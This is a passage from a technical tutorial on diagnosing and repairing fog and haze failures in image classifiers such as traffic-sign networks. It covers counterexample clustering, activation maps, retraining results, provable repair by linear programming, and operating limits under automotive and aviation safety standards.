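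Attaoui and colleagues also report that in their earlier user study, five random pictures per group were enough for people to identify the cause correctly. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues got more mixed results in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). Their 15 participants looked at groups of photographs in which a network had missed an object. Some groups came from two clustering methods, and the others were random samples of errors. The participants described where they thought the network does badly, and the researchers tested each of the 180 descriptions on up to 40 matching photographs.

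People were more often right with the clustered groups than with random errors. But different people often described the same group differently, and descriptions that fitted more of the photographs were no more likely to be right. If 18 of 20 failing signs have a tree behind them, it is still only a guess that trees cause the failures. To test it, the engineer has to collect other signs with trees behind them and check whether they fail early too.

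The participants worked with ordinary photographs, so whether engineers diagnose a network better with hazy or blurred counterexamples remains an open question.

### Which parts of the picture decide the answer

Another approach is to look inside the network for the parts of the picture that support each class. AR2 uses class activation maps, which suit convolutional networks that average their last set of features over the picture and then compute a weighted sum for each class. For class c, the map is

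M_c = Σ w_k · f_k

where f_k is the k-th feature at each position in the picture, and w_k is that feature's weight in the score of class c. Averaging M_c over all positions gives the score of class c, apart from a constant.

Subtracting the map for the strongest wrong class from the map for the correct class therefore gives a map whose average is the margin, again apart from a constant. This helps with diagnosis because it shows how much each region of the picture contributes to the margin. The table gives invented values for a 70 km/h sign that a network starts to classify as 50 km/h at a haze level of 0.45. The constant is set to zero and the regions are equal in size.

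| Region | Clear picture | Haze level 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| First digit | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Second digit | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Rim | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Background | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Average (the margin) | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The haze has weakened the support from the first digit, which distinguishes 70 from 50. The rim's contribution has also shifted towards the wrong answer, although the rim looks the same on both signs. The engineer might check whether the training pictures of 50 km/h signs happen to have paler rims.

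It is better to compare the maps for the clear picture, the failure and a few levels in between than the maps just before and just after the answer changes. The two pictures at the ends of DeepCert's final interval differ by at most 0.002 in any value, less than one brightness step in an image file. The maps change continuously with the picture, so these two will look almost identical. The answer changes because the margin has passed zero, usually after a gradual decline that the wider comparison covers.

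In *AR2*'s examples, the maps of ordinary networks concentrate on the object in clear pictures but shift or break up in corrupted ones. This shows where the evidence changed, but not why the network learned to use that evidence.

### Retraining on failures

The most common response to counterexamples is to add them to the training data. According to the DeepCert web page, counterexamples allow developers to improve a network step by step, but the page doesn't explain how, and Paterson and colleagues report no retraining. The wildfire team looks for the background textures or fire patterns behind each failure and uses them to choose new training data, but *veriFIRE* gives no results for a retrained detector.

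Dreossi and colleagues measured the effect of adding counterexamples to the training data. They trained squeezeDet on 1,500 artificial scenes, then added 750 counterexamples and trained it again. They tested the retrained network on 750 other counterexamples to the original network. Precision is the share of reported cars that are real, and recall is the share of real cars that the network finds.

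| Training pictures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original scenes | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Ordinary additions (cropped, mirrored and blurred scenes) | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Counterexamples from random search | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Counterexamples from evenly spread search | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Adding counterexamples to the training set helped more than ordinary additions did. Training with 250 pictures chosen using the error table gave a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.87, nearly the same result as with three times as many random counterexamples. Repeated rounds of retraining did not reduce accuracy on the original test scenes.

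Clusters can also guide the choice of new training pictures. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) uses groups of failures this way and reports a significant gain in accuracy. *MedQ-Engine* (2026) does something similar for AI models that judge the quality of medical images. It clusters only the cases that a model repeatedly gets wrong, then searches a pool of unlabelled pictures for ones similar to the centre of each cluster. For hazy signs, the engineer could search for real photographs like those that fail early, to avoid training on artificial haze.

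*AR2* trains on ordinary corrupted pictures instead of searching for failures. In each round, it first adjusts the network so that its activation maps for both clear and corrupted pictures match the original network's maps for the clear ones. It then trains the network on the correct labels. The table gives some of its results on CIFAR-10. The scores compare the network's errors with those of a reference network, which scores 100, so lower is better.

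| Condition | Original network | Trained on labels only | *AR2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 38.5 | 29.8 | 20.5 |
| Motion blur | 74.2 | 60.3 | 24.3 |
| Defocus blur | 64.6 | 55.3 | 27.6 |
| Contrast | 51.1 | 32.5 | 18.6 |

The error rate on clear pictures fell too, from 8.6 per cent to between 6.1 and 7.5 per cent. On ImageNet, it was 23.9 per cent before the repair and 23.8 to 24.5 per cent afterwards, so most of the repaired networks lost a little accuracy on clear pictures.

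The comparison with training on labels only probably exaggerates the value of matching the maps. After training on noisy pictures, the labels-only network still scored 166 on Gaussian noise. A rival method, AugMix, scored 68.5 by mixing general-purpose distortions into the training pictures. This suggests better settings could have greatly improved the labels-only network.

Each *AR2* repair targets one condition and produces a separate network, so covering 15 conditions takes 15 networks. To see whether a repair harms performance under other conditions, *AR2* tested every repaired network on the 14 conditions it had not trained on. On CIFAR-10, only seven of the 210 scores got worse, six after the contrast repair and one after the fog repair. On ImageNet, 72 of 210 got worse, by 0.84 points on average. An engineer who repairs a sign classifier for fog should therefore rerun the blur and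 contrast tests too.

### Testing again after retraining

A retrained network usually does well on the pictures used to retrain it, so testing it on those pictures proves little. Other pictures from the same search are a better test, but they can still make the network look better than it is. Dreossi and colleagues repeated their cycle of search and retraining, and kept half of each new set of counterexamples for testing. The table gives the precision.

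| Test pictures | Original network | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test scenes | 0.985 | 0.988 | 0.990 |
| First counterexamples | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Second counterexamples | | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Third counterexamples | | | 0.53 |

After one round of retraining, precision on the first counterexamples had risen to 0.82, but a new search found scenes on which it was only 0.59. The retrained network still had many failures, which the old test set no longer represented.

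The score on a new set of counterexamples is always low, because a scene enters the set only if the current network does badly on it. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that the network got worse. A better sign of progress is how hard the new failures are to find. The three searches took about 6, 14 and 26 hours, and Dreossi and colleagues stopped a fourth after more than 50 hours.

For haze, the engineer should set aside some signs before the first search and never use them for training. After each round, the share of these signs that the network misclassifies within the operating conditions gives a fair estimate of its failure rate in artificial haze. This estimate may not hold for real fog, because the network may have learned to recognise the formula used to generate the haze. Some of the final tests should therefore use a different haze colour, fog that thickens with distance and,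 above all, photographs taken in real fog.

### Repair with a proof

Even on the pictures used for retraining, a network may still fail at a haze level between those in the training set. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) presents a way to change a network's weights that guarantees it will classify a picture correctly at every fog level from clear to full strength.

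Like ExactLine, the method divides the line from the clear picture to the foggy one into pieces on which the margin is linear. If the margin is positive at both ends of a piece, it is positive everywhere between them. The repair therefore only has to make the margin positive at these finitely many endpoints.

For example, the one-pixel classifier from the earlier sections fails at levels between 0.05 and 0.15, and we want it to be right at every level up to 0.4. The pieces end at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, where the margins are 0.05, −0.05, 0.15 and 0.05. Adding 0.06 to the score of the correct class raises the margins to 0.11, 0.01, 0.21 and 0.11. All four are positive, so the classifier is right over the whole range.

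The repair also adds 0.06 to the score of the counterexample's correct class on every other picture. A picture of another class is now misclassified, even without haze, if its own class used to beat this one by less than 0.06.

In a real network, changing a weight in an early layer also changes which ReLUs are on, so the pieces move. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by keeping two copies of the network. The first copy stays fixed and determines which ReLUs are on, while the second computes the scores. If only one layer of the second copy changes, the margin at each point depends linearly on the change. Linear programming then finds the smallest change to that layer that satisfies every condition, or proves that none exists.

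They tested this on a network that correctly classifies 96.5 per cent of clear handwritten digits but only 19.5 per cent of foggy ones. They repaired the network along the lines for 100 digits, which gave 16,024 points, and compared the result with fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on pictures sampled from those lines. The table gives accuracies for 10,000 digits not used in the repair.

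| Method | Foggy digits (%) | Clear digits (%) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 19.5 | 96.5 | |
| Provable repair, second layer | 62.4 | 94.1 | 11 min |
| Provable repair, last layer | 65.5 | 90.6 | 18 s |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 57.2 | 65.1 | 3 s |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 79.5 | 93.3 | 2 s |

Sotoudeh and Thakur emphasise that fine-tuning depends heavily on its settings and can make a network misclassify images it used to get right. In one run with the higher learning rate, accuracy fell to about 11 per cent on both foggy and clear digits. But with the lower rate, fine-tuning on 100 lines did better than last-layer repair on both. Provable repair did better when few pictures were available. With ten lines, repairing the second layer gave an accuracy of 50.2 per cent on foggy digits and 95.2 per cent on clear ones, compared with 47.0 and 88.2 per cent for the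 better fine-tuning run.

The guarantee covers only the 100 repaired digits, and the repaired network still fails on more than a third of new foggy digits. An engineer with enough pictures could fine-tune at several learning rates, keep the best network and check it on the same 100 lines. Dividing all these lines into pieces took one second, so this check is quick for a network of this size.

Researchers have since extended provable repair to other kinds of network. *WARP* (2026) repairs text-classifying transformers by changing one layer near the end. It approximates the effect of each change as linear, adds conditions to preserve correct answers, and repeats the process several times.

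### Switching networks or limiting their use

An engineer can also leave the networks unchanged and control when the system uses each one. Paterson and colleagues suggest that a system with a haze sensor could switch networks as the haze thickens, for example from 3A to 3B when the haze level reaches about 0.7. They did not build or test such a system.

A visibility sensor alone would not be enough, because the haze level also depends on the distance to the sign. In fog with a visibility of 150 m, a sign has a haze level of 0.86 at 100 m, 0.7 at about 60 m and 0.33 at 20 m. A car approaching the sign would start with 3B and then switch to 3A. It would be simpler to use 3A throughout and wait until the sign is closer than 60 m. At 70 km/h, the car would still have about three seconds before passing the sign.

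Switching makes more sense when one network is far better in a lasting condition, such as fog that stays all morning at a fixed camera. *AR2*'s specialised networks would also need switching, since each is repaired for a single condition. Switching makes the system depend on the sensor and the switching rule, so the engineer has to test what happens when the sensor is wrong.

If no available network is good enough, the engineer can narrow the operating conditions and add a check that stops the system from using the classifier outside them. The engineer should base the limit on the accuracy curve at the distance where the system reads signs, and allow for sensor error. Suppose the classifier is reliable down to a visibility of 300 m, and the sensor can overstate visibility by up to 20 per cent. A reading of 360 m may then mean a true visibility of 300 m, so the system should stop using the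 classifier at any reading below 360 m, although the driver will sometimes lose the function when it would have worked.

Attaoui and colleagues note that functional safety standards require engineers to judge how likely each failure scenario is, how much harm it could do and what to do about it. A group of similar counterexamples can describe such a scenario, but engineers need other data, such as weather records, to estimate how likely it is.

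Several current documents cover parts of this process. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. ISO 21448 covers hazards in road vehicles that occur without a malfunction. Engineers are expected to identify the conditions that trigger these hazards, such as fog that makes a classifier misread a speed limit. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning says that developers are expected to define the operating conditions and monitor whether the system stays within them. An accuracy curve can help set the limits of those conditions, and counterexamples just outside the limits are good test cases for the monitor.
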